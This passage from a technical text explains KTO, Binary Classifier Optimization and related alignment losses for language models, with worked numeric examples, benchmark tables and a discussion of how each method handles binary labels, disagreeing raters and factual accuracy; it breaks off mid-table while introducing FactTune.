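In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person had α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. An α below 1 means that each further dollar adds a little less value than the one before, and a λ above 1 means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion).

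Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and costs $100 otherwise. Its average payout is $60, but most people would accept far less to give it up. With the median values, winning is worth 57.5 and losing −129.5, so the gamble is worth 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5 = 20.1. A certain gain of about $30 has the same value. (The full theory also has a weighting function, because people overestimate the chance of rare events. KTO leaves it out on the grounds that users never see the full distribution of a model's possible answers.)

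Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the dollars with an answer's implied reward, r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Unlike DPO's implied reward, this one has no factor β. They then define a class of human-aware losses, or HALOs, which have the form

average of a · v(r(x, y) − reference point) + C

The reference point is the average implied reward over some distribution of answers, and v must be non-decreasing. Neither a nor C may depend on the policy or the reference model. DPO fits this definition once the reward includes β, with the rejected answer's reward as the reference point, v = log σ and a = −1. PPO's usual loss also fits.

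Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses, DPO and a simplified offline PPO, with two methods outside that class. Conditional SFT tags each training answer as good or bad, and SLiC combines a ranking loss with ordinary language modelling. On seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, the human-aware losses did at least as well at every size, but the gap was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. This is weak evidence that human psychology explains the results, because the comparison covers only four methods and a loss can meet the definition of a human-aware loss without any loss aversion.

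The offline PPO matched DPO on six of the seven models, even though its rewards were simply +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. This suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough for training.

### The loss

KTO replaces the power function in Tversky and Kahneman's formula with the logistic function σ, because the exponent α makes training numerically unstable. For one labelled answer, the loss is

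- λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the answer is good
- λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the answer is bad

λ_D and λ_U are weights for good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the same prompt, which equals the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. A good answer therefore counts as a gain only if its log-probability has risen by more than that average.

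Suppose the policy starts from the earlier reference model, and training moves its probabilities for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "I don't know" from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The KL divergence is then 0.11. With β and both weights equal to 1, the losses are:

| Answer and label | r | r − z₀ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", good | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| "Sydney", bad | −0.69 | −0.80 | 0.31 |
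| "I don't know", good | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| "I don't know", bad | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Every loss started at 0.50. Halving the probability of "Sydney" has cut its loss substantially, while the small rise for "Canberra" barely exceeds the reference point, so its loss has barely fallen. The last two rows show how much the loss for an abstention depends on whether the dataset designer labels it good or bad.

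KTO also assigns different losses to the two policies that had the same DPO loss. The first policy gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 and Sydney 0.20, while the second gives them 0.06 and 0.02. If the second policy puts the remaining 92% on "I don't know", its KTO loss on the example "Canberra, good" is 0.98, compared with 0.48 for the first.

Ethayarajh and colleagues say the reference point, z₀, keeps a model from making progress by bluntly raising a good answer's reward, because the KL divergence rises too. However, they hold z₀ constant when they compute the gradient, to keep training stable. Each step on a good answer therefore raises its probability and each step on a bad answer lowers it, whatever z₀ is. The reference point only affects the size of the change, so it restrains the model less than the KL penalty in RLHF does.

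### Estimating the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would mean scoring every possible answer to a prompt, and *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) calls it computationally intractable. Sampling answers from the policy would give an approximation, but a slow one. KTO instead uses answers that are already in memory. In a small batch of m examples, it matches each prompt with the next example's answer and the last prompt with the first answer. It then computes

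ẑ₀ = max(0, average of log [π(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i)] over the mismatched pairs)

Suppose a batch contains the question about Australia's capital, a request for a recipe and a request for a poem, each with a rated answer. The program scores the recipe as an answer to the geography question, the poem as an answer to the recipe request, and "Canberra" as an answer to the poem request. If the three log-ratios are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, then ẑ₀ is their average, 0.1, for all three examples. If the average were negative, ẑ₀ would be 0, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

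The correctly matched answers would distort the estimate because dataset builders often chose them as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their rewards tend to be extreme. Mismatched pairs also distort it. A policy hardly ever replies to a geography question with a recipe, so the estimate mostly measures how far training has changed the probability of irrelevant text. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this bias but reply that a person's reference point is also biased, towards answers the person has recently judged.

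The estimate requires an extra pass through the model. Developers who have already run SFT on the same good answers can skip it and set z₀ to zero, since their estimate would soon fall close to zero anyway.

### Weights for unbalanced labels

Real feedback seldom contains equal numbers of good and bad labels. With n_D good examples and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

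1 ≤ (λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U) ≤ 1.5

With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, a developer can give each bad answer a weight of λ_U = 1 and each good answer a weight λ_D between 10 and 15. At λ_D = 13.33, the good answers have a total weight of 13,330 and the bad ones 10,000, a ratio of about 4 to 3. This range comes from experiments, not theory, and equal totals worked best on one dataset.

The rule favours good answers, the reverse of loss aversion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes KTO's main idea as giving a thumbs-down a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, but it lists the default weights as 1 and 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that good answers matter more because most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. Where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic text, they suggest giving bad answers the larger total weight.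 The same reasoning could apply to false answers.

The weights also determine what happens to an answer with mixed ratings. If a share q of its ratings are good, the loss formula implies that KTO makes the answer more likely when

q · λ_D > (1 − q) · λ_U

With equal weights, training pushes the model towards an answer if a majority of its ratings are good. With λ_D = 13.33 and λ_U = 1, only 7% need to be good. If one user in ten gave "Sydney" a thumbs-up as Australia's capital, training would push the model towards "Sydney", because its share of good ratings is slightly above the average for that dataset. With λ_D = 1 and λ_U = 3, more than 75% of the ratings would need to be good.

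### The 2024 data experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on the same data. They split each of n preference pairs into one good and one bad example, which gave KTO 2n labels, and trained the same seven models with each method. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the target answers from the SFT data. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the four smaller-scale Pythia models showed no significant difference.

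The largest gain came from training Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The scores in the table are percentages. GSM8K tests school mathematics, BBH tests hard reasoning, HumanEval tests programming, and TydiQA tests answering questions in several languages about a supplied passage.

| Test | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
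| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but by less than a point on MMLU, which depends more on stored knowledge. The last column shows the results when Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer to each prompt, so that KTO could not benefit from seeing both halves of a pair. This halved the data, but KTO still beat DPO on GSM8K by ten points.

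Most of KTO's gain seems to come from the shape of its loss. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, the curve that DPO uses, lowered KTO's scores to 42.5 on GSM8K and 43.2 on BBH, close to DPO's. Fixing the reference point at zero lowered them less, to 49.5 and 49.0. Adding loss aversion by counting bad answers twice as much as good ones (λ_D = 0.5) lowered the BBH score to 30.5.

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller advantage for KTO on GSM8K. Starting from an instruction-tuned Mistral model, KTO scored 38.3 and DPO 33.6, but SFT alone reached 37.7. The size of KTO's lead in mathematics therefore depends heavily on the starting model and training set-up.

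Two further experiments removed more of the paired structure. In the first, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers from Llama-7B's training data and kept all the bad ones. At 90%, one good answer remained for every ten bad ones, so most bad answers no longer had a preferred counterpart. With λ_D raised to 13.33, the model still had a higher win rate than the same model trained with DPO on all the pairs.

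In the second experiment, they trained Mistral-7B with KTO on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model's win rate against the dataset's own answers was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the experiment shows that KTO can still work with much less data, but not that KTO outperforms DPO when trained on the reduced data.

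Human annotators saw a larger difference between the two fully trained models. They preferred the KTO model's reply to the dataset's in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, and the DPO model's reply to the dataset's in 62.1%. But they skipped questions that required specialist knowledge, such as coding, where a false statement is hardest to notice.

KTO also depended less on prior SFT. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, Llama models trained with KTO alone were competitive with those that had SFT first. Models trained with DPO alone gave much longer answers and went on to write whole imaginary conversations. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this hallucination, but it is a failure to stop and is little evidence of whether the models' statements are true. Saeidi and colleagues confirmed the pattern on Mistral-7B. Without SFT, the KTO model scored about as well as an SFT model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation,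 while the DPO and IPO models scored lower.

Liu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on KTO, later compared offline with on-policy training. On-policy training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high for KTO, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Changes to the loss and the reference model allowed offline training to close the gap, but only if the reference model already assigned reasonably high probability to the answers in the dataset. A large set of stored ratings of another system's answers may therefore be less useful than its size suggests, and adding more ratings of the same kind may not help.

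### Tests on factual questions

Ethayarajh and colleagues did not count false answers in any of their 2024 experiments. They measured helpfulness, reasoning, programming and knowledge, the last with MMLU, where the model must answer every question. Saeidi and colleagues included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 49.5 on it after SFT, 67.0 after KTO and about a point higher than that after DPO. KTO's large improvement over SFT came from ordinary preference data, with no labels for truth.

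Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test using labels for truth. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, they built training statements from map data about places and roads and labelled each one factual or hallucinated. A program could produce the labels because the statements came from a structured database. For example, the database lists one restaurant in Beijing as a noodle restaurant, so a statement that it is a fast-food restaurant is labelled "hallucinated".

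They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about Beijing. One question gives two names, one of them invented, and asks which is a real place in the city. A third option is "none of the others". The scores below come from a version that also allowed "cannot determine", and are averages over questions about places, their relations and their attributes.

| Training | Correct answers |
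|---|---|
| None | 35.1% |
| SFT | 34.5% |
| DPO | 36.2% |
| KTO, β = 0.5 | 36.1% |
| KTO, β = 0.3 | 36.7% |
| KTO, β = 0.1 | 37.5% |
| ORPO, another preference method | 41.3% |

KTO's best result is 2.4 points above the untrained model and 1.2 above DPO. Both gaps are small enough to be chance on a test of this size. The untrained model also did no better than random guessing on the version without "cannot determine", scoring 34.5% against 35.5%. The failures include wrongly choosing "none of the others" and declining to answer, so the failure rate is not a hallucination rate. A large gain would have meant that the model had learned local facts, which is different from learning to avoid statements it can't support.

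Wang and colleagues reached 48.6% by giving β a different value for each type of question. The result is hard to interpret because accuracy on questions about whether places exist rose from 43.3% to 57.2%, even though β was 0.1 for those questions in both this run and the best ordinary KTO run. The model also lost 5.3 points on MMLU, compared with 0.2 after ordinary KTO, so improving its performance on Beijing may have reduced its general knowledge.

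### Ignoring the easiest and hardest examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations for KTO's results on data that came from preference pairs. One concerns which examples the loss ignores. The size of the push that an answer receives is

λβ · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)), where z = r − z₀

multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Their Proposition 4.1 states that the push tends to zero as z goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that this gradient stays bounded. The table compares the weights for a good answer under KTO and a preferred answer under DPO, leaving out the common factor β. For DPO, the first column is the margin.

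| βz, or DPO margin | DPO weight | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO and KTO both stop training on examples that the policy has already learned. When the policy has moved far in the wrong direction on an example, DPO gives that example nearly full weight, while KTO gives it almost none. KTO therefore avoids fitting such examples when their labels are mistaken, but underfits them when their labels are correct but hard to learn. To reduce that risk, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend more passes through the data and a smaller β, which keeps βz closer to zero.

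The filter has no effect at the start of training because the policy and the reference model are identical, so z is zero for every answer, however improbable, and every label has its maximum weight. KTO can ignore a wrong label only after other examples have moved the policy against it. That may happen when the wrong label is an occasional misclick. But if users consistently reward confident statements about Sydney, the false labels all move the policy in the same direction, and the filter does not remove them.

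### What preferences leave undetermined

The other explanation is that a model can fit people's preferences without maximising the value they get from its answers. Theorem 4.2 shows that, if the reference point stays fixed, a shift in reward can change the values from a logistic value function even when it leaves Bradley–Terry preferences and the optimal RLHF policy unchanged.

Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, with β = 1 and a reference point of 0. Their values are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(0) = 0.50. If both rewards rise by 2, the values become 0.95 and 0.88, but the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer stays at 73%. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether a person finds both answers poor or both excellent.

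The result depends on holding the reference point fixed. In the definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average reward. If it also rose by 2, the two increases would cancel and the values would not change. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why human annotators favoured KTO over DPO by more than GPT-4 did, but the theorem doesn't prove that KTO produces answers people value more.

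### When raters disagree

Theorem 4.3 deals with contradictory preferences. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" and 40% the reverse, and that the reference model gives Canberra a probability of 0.2 and Sydney 0.8. DPO's loss is lowest when its predicted preference for Canberra is exactly 60%, so the optimal policy satisfies

π(Canberra) / π(Sydney) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) · π_ref(Canberra) / π_ref(Sydney)

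With p = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5² × 0.25 = 0.5625. Canberra's probability is then 0.5625 / 1.5625 = 0.36. DPO has moved the model towards the majority's answer, but the model still says "Sydney" 64% of the time. The general condition for this outcome is

p^(1/β) · π_ref(majority answer) < (1 − p)^(1/β) · π_ref(minority answer)

Here that is 0.072 < 0.128. DPO's implied reward is still higher for Canberra. The policy gives Sydney the higher probability because the KL penalty keeps it near a reference model that gave Sydney a much higher probability. RLHF with the same rewards and the same β would therefore have the same optimum.

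The problem is much rarer at the usual setting of β = 0.1. The first factor becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises Canberra's probability in this example to 0.94. The minority's answer would win only if the reference model favoured it by more than about 58 to 1, which means giving it a probability above 98%. With a narrower majority, smaller odds are enough.

For KTO, each preference for Canberra becomes the labels "Canberra, good" and "Sydney, bad", and each opposite preference becomes the reverse. When λ_D = λ_U = λ, the loss on this prompt is a constant plus

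λ(2p − 1) · [σ(u_S) − σ(u_C)]

where u_C and u_S are β(r − z₀) for Canberra and Sydney. Since 2p − 1 is positive, a training step raises the probability of Canberra relative to Sydney. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for a prompt with only two possible answers and a reference point held constant during the step.

The current version of the theorem thus compares DPO's optimum with the direction of KTO's update. This is weaker than comparing two optima, because the direction of an update doesn't determine where training stops. DPO's first step is also towards Canberra, and its gradient in that direction is twice as large as KTO's for each pair (0.05 against 0.025). A policy could follow KTO's update for many steps and still be no better than DPO's optimum if the developer stops training when the probability of Canberra is 0.36.

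Under the formula, the update in this two-answer case never reverses direction, so enough steps would take Canberra's probability towards 1. The same would happen with a majority of 51%, because the KL term has no gradient to pull the policy back. However, the steps shrink as training continues, and a real network shares its parameters across many prompts, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an ordinary training run.

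As with DPO, favouring the majority improves factual accuracy only if the majority is right. Ethayarajh and colleagues raise a related concern about fairness, because KTO favours the majority however strongly the minority objects.

### Choosing between KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback is already binary, especially when good and bad labels are unbalanced. If the data are preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, they expect DPO to do better because KTO may underfit. They favour KTO when the pairs are noisier, as they believe is true of most public datasets and even some preferences produced by language models.

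Developers who switch from DPO to KTO usually need a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of about 8 billion parameters. Most of their comparisons used DPO's default rate for both methods, which may have understated KTO's performance. If the rate is too high, the implied rewards of good and bad answers both fall, much as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found with DPO. Hugging Face's TRL library still supports KTO through its *KTO Trainer*.

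A fact-checker's verdicts on single answers suit KTO well because they are binary and often unbalanced. Later methods also apply the loss to single sentences within a long answer. But the usual weighting rule favours producing more good answers over avoiding bad ones, so a developer who mainly wants fewer false statements has reason to test a larger λ_U, the weight on bad answers.

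## Binary labels as a classifier: Binary Classifier Optimization

Good-or-bad labels can also be used to train an ordinary classifier to predict the label. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO's implied reward r, which includes the factor β, as the classifier's score, so the predicted probability that an answer is good is σ(r). The loss is the standard cross-entropy, −log σ(r) for a good answer and −log σ(−r) for a bad one. The classifier has no separate network, so training can improve its predictions only by changing the policy.

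Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) needs the same data as KTO, but its loss is provably an upper bound on DPO's. KTO's loss cannot be an upper bound, because with equal weights it never exceeds 2 for one good and one bad answer, while DPO's loss has no upper limit.

### The bound and the reward shift

Suppose a prompt has a good answer with reward a and a bad answer with reward b. The classifier gives both correct labels the joint probability

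σ(a) · σ(−b) = 1 / [(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b)] = 1 / [1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b]

DPO's predicted probability that the good answer wins the comparison is σ(a − b) = 1 / [1 + e^(b−a)]. The first denominator is larger by e^(−a) + e^b, which is always positive, so the first probability is smaller and its negative logarithm is larger:

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log σ(−b)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the classifier's loss. With rewards of 3 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one, the DPO loss is 0.127. The classifier's loss is 0.049 for the good answer and 1.313 for the bad one, 1.362 in total. The policy ranks the answers correctly, but the classifier still predicts that the bad answer is good because its reward is above zero.

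Subtracting the same number δ from both rewards doesn't change the DPO loss, but it can bring the bound closer to it. With δ = 2, the rewards become 1 and −1 and the classifier's loss falls to 0.627. For a single pair, the best δ is the midpoint of the two rewards. Unpaired data have no midpoints, so BCO sets δ halfway between the average rewards of good and bad answers, and updates it with a moving average.

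A single shift δ for the whole dataset can't suit every prompt. If a second prompt has a good answer with reward −1 and a bad one with reward −3, δ is 0 and the classifier's loss is 1.362 on each prompt, compared with 0.127 for DPO.

### What an upper bound promises

If the classifier's loss on a pair falls below 0.1, the DPO loss on that pair is also below 0.1. But a step that lowers the classifier's loss doesn't necessarily lower the DPO loss. Without a shift, moving the chosen and rejected rewards from 3 and 1 to 1 and 0 cuts the classifier's loss from 1.362 to 1.006, while the DPO loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313. This can't happen with a single pair if the shift δ always stays at the midpoint of the two rewards, because both losses then depend only on the margin, but it can happen when many prompts share one shift.

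Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the bound may not minimise the DPO loss, and that the remaining gap could affect how well the model generalises. Even if minimising the bound did minimise the DPO loss, the method would have only DPO's guarantees, which concern raters' preferences rather than truth.

### Good and bad labels from different prompts

The proof compares two answers to the same prompt. With unpaired data, the average loss on good examples plus the average loss on bad ones gives the same bound only if both sets contain the same mix of prompts. The *BCO Trainer* page of Hugging Face's TRL documentation describes a model that writes well but codes badly, so its thumbs-up labels come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down labels mostly from coding prompts.

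Distribution matching, an optional correction in the library, weights each bad example by how much more common prompts like its own are among the good examples than among the bad ones. A small classifier estimates this density ratio from a numerical summary of each prompt.

Suppose that writing makes up 80% of the good prompts and 20% of the bad ones, and coding makes up the rest. A bad writing answer then gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a bad coding answer gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The library's default limits are 0.5 and 10, so the coding weight rises to 0.5. Writing's share of the total weight on bad examples is then 67%, up from 20% without weighting and closer to its 80% share of the good ones.

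A drawback of the correction is that it gives less weight to the failures that users reported most often. If the model's false statements are mostly about code, the labels on those statements lose weight. The correction also can't help with a kind of prompt that has only good labels, since there are no bad examples to weight.

The version of the BCO paper published in 2025 leaves out distribution matching. Its experiments all use datasets with two answers per prompt, where the distribution mismatch hardly arises, so they don't show how well BCO works on feedback from real users.

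### Comparisons with DPO and KTO

Jung and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained the models with each loss on UltraFeedback and on Capybara, a smaller preference dataset. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The classifier loss without a shift always improved on SFT but did worse than DPO, as did KTO in most cases. With the shift, BCO roughly matched DPO. It scored higher than DPO for the two larger models on UltraFeedback, but the differences were not statistically significant.

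BCO beat DPO for all four models on HelpSteer2, a dataset with helpfulness ratings for two answers to each prompt. For DPO, the answer with the higher rating was the preferred one. For BCO and KTO, a rating of 4 counted as good and anything lower as bad. Only 38.65% of the answers were good by this standard, which means that in about 23% of the 7,221 pairs both answers were bad. DPO was trained to favour the better answer in these pairs, while BCO was trained to avoid both. This difference in labels may explain part of BCO's lead.

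The next table gives results for two instruction-tuned models after training on HelpSteer2. AlpacaEval 2 is the length-controlled win rate, and Arena-Hard is the win rate against an older GPT-4 model on difficult prompts, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
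| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| IPO | 30.3 | 20.4 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the Llama model gained 2.5 points from KTO, 5.1 from DPO and 7.7 from BCO. All three methods slightly lowered the Qwen model's score there. BCO had the highest Arena-Hard score for both models, but its lead over DPO was small compared with the margins of error.

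KTO may have been at a disadvantage. Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every loss. In most of the tests it was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the starting value that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for KTO on models of about 8 billion parameters. For HelpSteer2, Jung and colleagues also report that KTO used a weight of 1.58 on bad answers, although bad answers were already the majority. Unless this is a misprint, good answers had only 0.4 times the total weight of bad ones, far below the recommended range of 1 to 1.5.

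Longer answers may also have raised BCO's win rates in the GPT-4o comparisons, which did not control for length. The 3-billion-parameter models wrote longer answers when trained with BCO than with any other loss. On Capybara, for example, the Llama model averaged 417 tokens after BCO, 387 after DPO and 323 after KTO. None of the tests counted false statements, so BCO's effect on hallucination remains unknown.

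### Where BCO and KTO differ

KTO's reference point can't fall below zero, which Jung and colleagues argue limits KTO. The average implied reward of the reference model's own answers is −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. After SFT on the same data, the training answers resemble the reference model's, so their average reward should fall too. BCO's reference point, δ, can fall with it. In a KTO run with Llama-3.1-8B, the reference point dropped to zero early in training and stayed there.

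The KTO model also ended much closer to the reference model than the DPO and BCO models did. This fits the argument about the reference point, but a learning rate that was too low for KTO would have a similar effect.

BCO also lacks KTO's filter for answers on which the policy has moved far in the wrong direction. Like DPO, it gives these answers almost full weight, whether they are hard to learn or mislabelled.

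Which behaviour works better seems to depend on the data and set-up. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO did worse in mathematics with a logarithmic loss, but they kept KTO's reference point, so the experiment did not test BCO.

### When people disagree about one answer

The shape of the loss also determines how far training pushes an answer with mixed labels. Suppose a share p of its labels are good, with p above one half. Let u be the implied reward minus the reference point, hold the reference point fixed, and ignore the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The average logarithmic loss is

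−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u)

Its derivative with respect to u is σ(u) − p, which is zero when σ(u) = p. Training therefore settles at u = log(p / (1 − p)), where the classifier's prediction equals the actual share of good labels. With equal weights, KTO's average loss is

p(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − p)σ(u) = p − (2p − 1)σ(u)

This loss keeps falling as u rises, so training never converges to a finite u. At p = 0.6, the gradient of the logarithmic loss reaches zero at u = 0.41, where KTO's gradient still pushes u upward with 96% of its initial magnitude.

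The table shows how far the logarithmic loss raises an answer's probability relative to the reference model if the reference point is zero. KTO doesn't limit this increase in any of these cases.

| Share of good labels, p | u at which training settles | Rise in probability, β = 1 | Rise in probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.2 times | 7 times |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 times | 58 times |
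| 0.75 | 1.10 | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 9 times | 3.5 billion times |

If 60% of users mark "Sydney" as a good answer and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.4, training with the logarithmic loss and β = 1 raises that probability only to 0.6, while KTO pushes it towards 1. This suggests that BCO should produce less overconfidence than KTO when users disagree.

At the common setting of β = 0.1, the protection is weak for short answers, because the limit of 58 matters only when the reference model gives an answer a probability below about 1.7%. Almost any long text falls below that threshold, but "Sydney" starts at 0.4 and would reach certainty after rising by a factor of 2.5. The limit also disappears when every label for an answer is good, even if there is only one label. These conclusions follow from the two formulas, not from measurements, and Jung and colleagues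 did not report how confident their models were in false answers.

### A separate reference point for each prompt

BCO's single shift treats all prompts alike. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, instead train a second network to estimate a value V(x) for each prompt. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), minimises

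½ (s − V(x) − τ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])²

where s is the answer's score, such as 1 for good and 0 for bad, and τ plays the part of β. For an answer with a share p of good labels, the implied reward settles at p − V(x), which is finite even when every label is good. The RLHF optimum minimises this loss, with V(x) equal to τ log Z(x), the term that cancels out in DPO.

Richemond and colleagues prove that this optimum is the only one if, for every prompt, the data include every answer the reference model could give and no others. Ordinary feedback falls far short of this condition. If each prompt has only one rated answer, V(x) could learn to predict that answer's label, and the loss would be zero without any change to the policy.

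In experiments on UltraFeedback, a PaLM 2 judge preferred DRO's answers to KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and in 57.5% for one with 3 billion. However, DRO trained on numerical scores, while KTO received only good or bad labels derived from those scores, so the result shows that DRO can use more detailed feedback, but not that it would beat KTO on thumbs-up data. The separate values seemed to help. In a shorter run, DRO's win rate against the SFT model was 76.6%, compared with 72.1% when all examples in a batch shared one value.

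### Good compared with what?

A simpler option is to fix the reference point at zero, which removes the need to estimate the KL divergence. The unpaired version of APO-zero, an alternative loss in Hugging Face's KTO trainer, does this. Its loss is −σ(r) for a good answer and σ(r) for a bad one. Apart from a constant, this is KTO with z₀ = 0, so KTO becomes APO-zero whenever its own reference point drops to zero. Like KTO, it has no stopping point when labels conflict.

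In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the original version for pairs and tested it only on them. They argue that whether an answer is good depends on the model being trained. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, raising the probability of an answer worth 8 can make the model worse, even if users liked that answer.

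Their experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct support this. They averaged the change in score over 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test with known answers. When about 80% of the preferred answers came from weaker models, APO-zero lowered the score by 2.0 points on one version and raised it by 1.3 on the other. When the preferred answers were GPT-4 Turbo's corrections of the model's own answers, the score rose by 2.9 and 4.4 points. A company that trains a new model on thumbs-up labels for an older one could face the same problem. Truth labels are less affected, because a correct statement is correct whichever model wrote it.

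### Bad labels that are only assumed

BCO can also fail when examples labelled bad have good qualities. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapted it to imitate one person's writing, using that person's past texts as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones. But those other texts also have good grammar and relevant content, so training against them pushes the model away from those qualities too.

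Their loss, C-BPO, subtracts an estimate of this overlap:

L_good(user) + max(0, L_bad(others) − α · L_bad(user)) / (1 − α)

L_good and L_bad are BCO's average losses for texts labelled good and bad. L_bad(user) is the loss on the user's own texts if they were labelled bad, and α is the estimated share of other people's writing that resembles the user's. The subtraction cancels the penalty on what the user's texts and other people's have in common. Ma and colleagues also found that BCO's reference point can drift when bad examples outnumber good ones, so they track the average rewards of the two groups separately.

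Mistral-7B was tested on five writing tasks, with each output scored by how many words it shared with the text the user had written (ROUGE-1). Plain BCO scored higher than KTO on every task, but lower than SFT trained only on the user's texts. C-BPO scored highest on all five tasks. For product reviews, the scores were 0.298 for KTO, 0.315 for BCO, 0.319 for SFT and 0.353 for C-BPO.

Word overlap measures resemblance, not accuracy, but fact-checking can create a similar problem. If a whole biography is labeled bad because of one false sentence, BCO also lowers the probability of its true sentences.

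## Preference pairs the model makes itself: FactTune, FLAME and self-play

Ranking biographies by the share of their claims that are true avoids part of the problem with whole-answer labels, because a biography with one false sentence can still rank above one with five. Self-generated pairs allow this without human raters.

### FactTune

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built such pairs for short biographies and for answers to medical questions. Their procedure, FactTune, has five steps:

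1. Sample several answers to each prompt (ten per biography, six per medical question).
2. Split each answer into atomic claims with GPT-3.5.
3. Score every claim, and average the scores over the answer.
4. Pair every answer with every other answer to the same prompt, mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, and drop ties.
5. Run SFT on all the sampled answers, then DPO on the pairs.

Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the biography training set yield up to 13,320.

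Tian and colleagues scored claims in two ways. The reference-based version uses FActScore, in which a small model checks each claim against Wikipedia. The reference-free version uses the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the model answers it 20 times, and a program groups matching answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.

Suppose a model writes three short descriptions of Canberra. When separately asked 20 times about each of three facts, it names Canberra as the capital all 20 times, gives its most common answer for when construction began 12 times, and gives its most common answer for who designed the city 9 times.

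| Answer | Claims | Wikipedia score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
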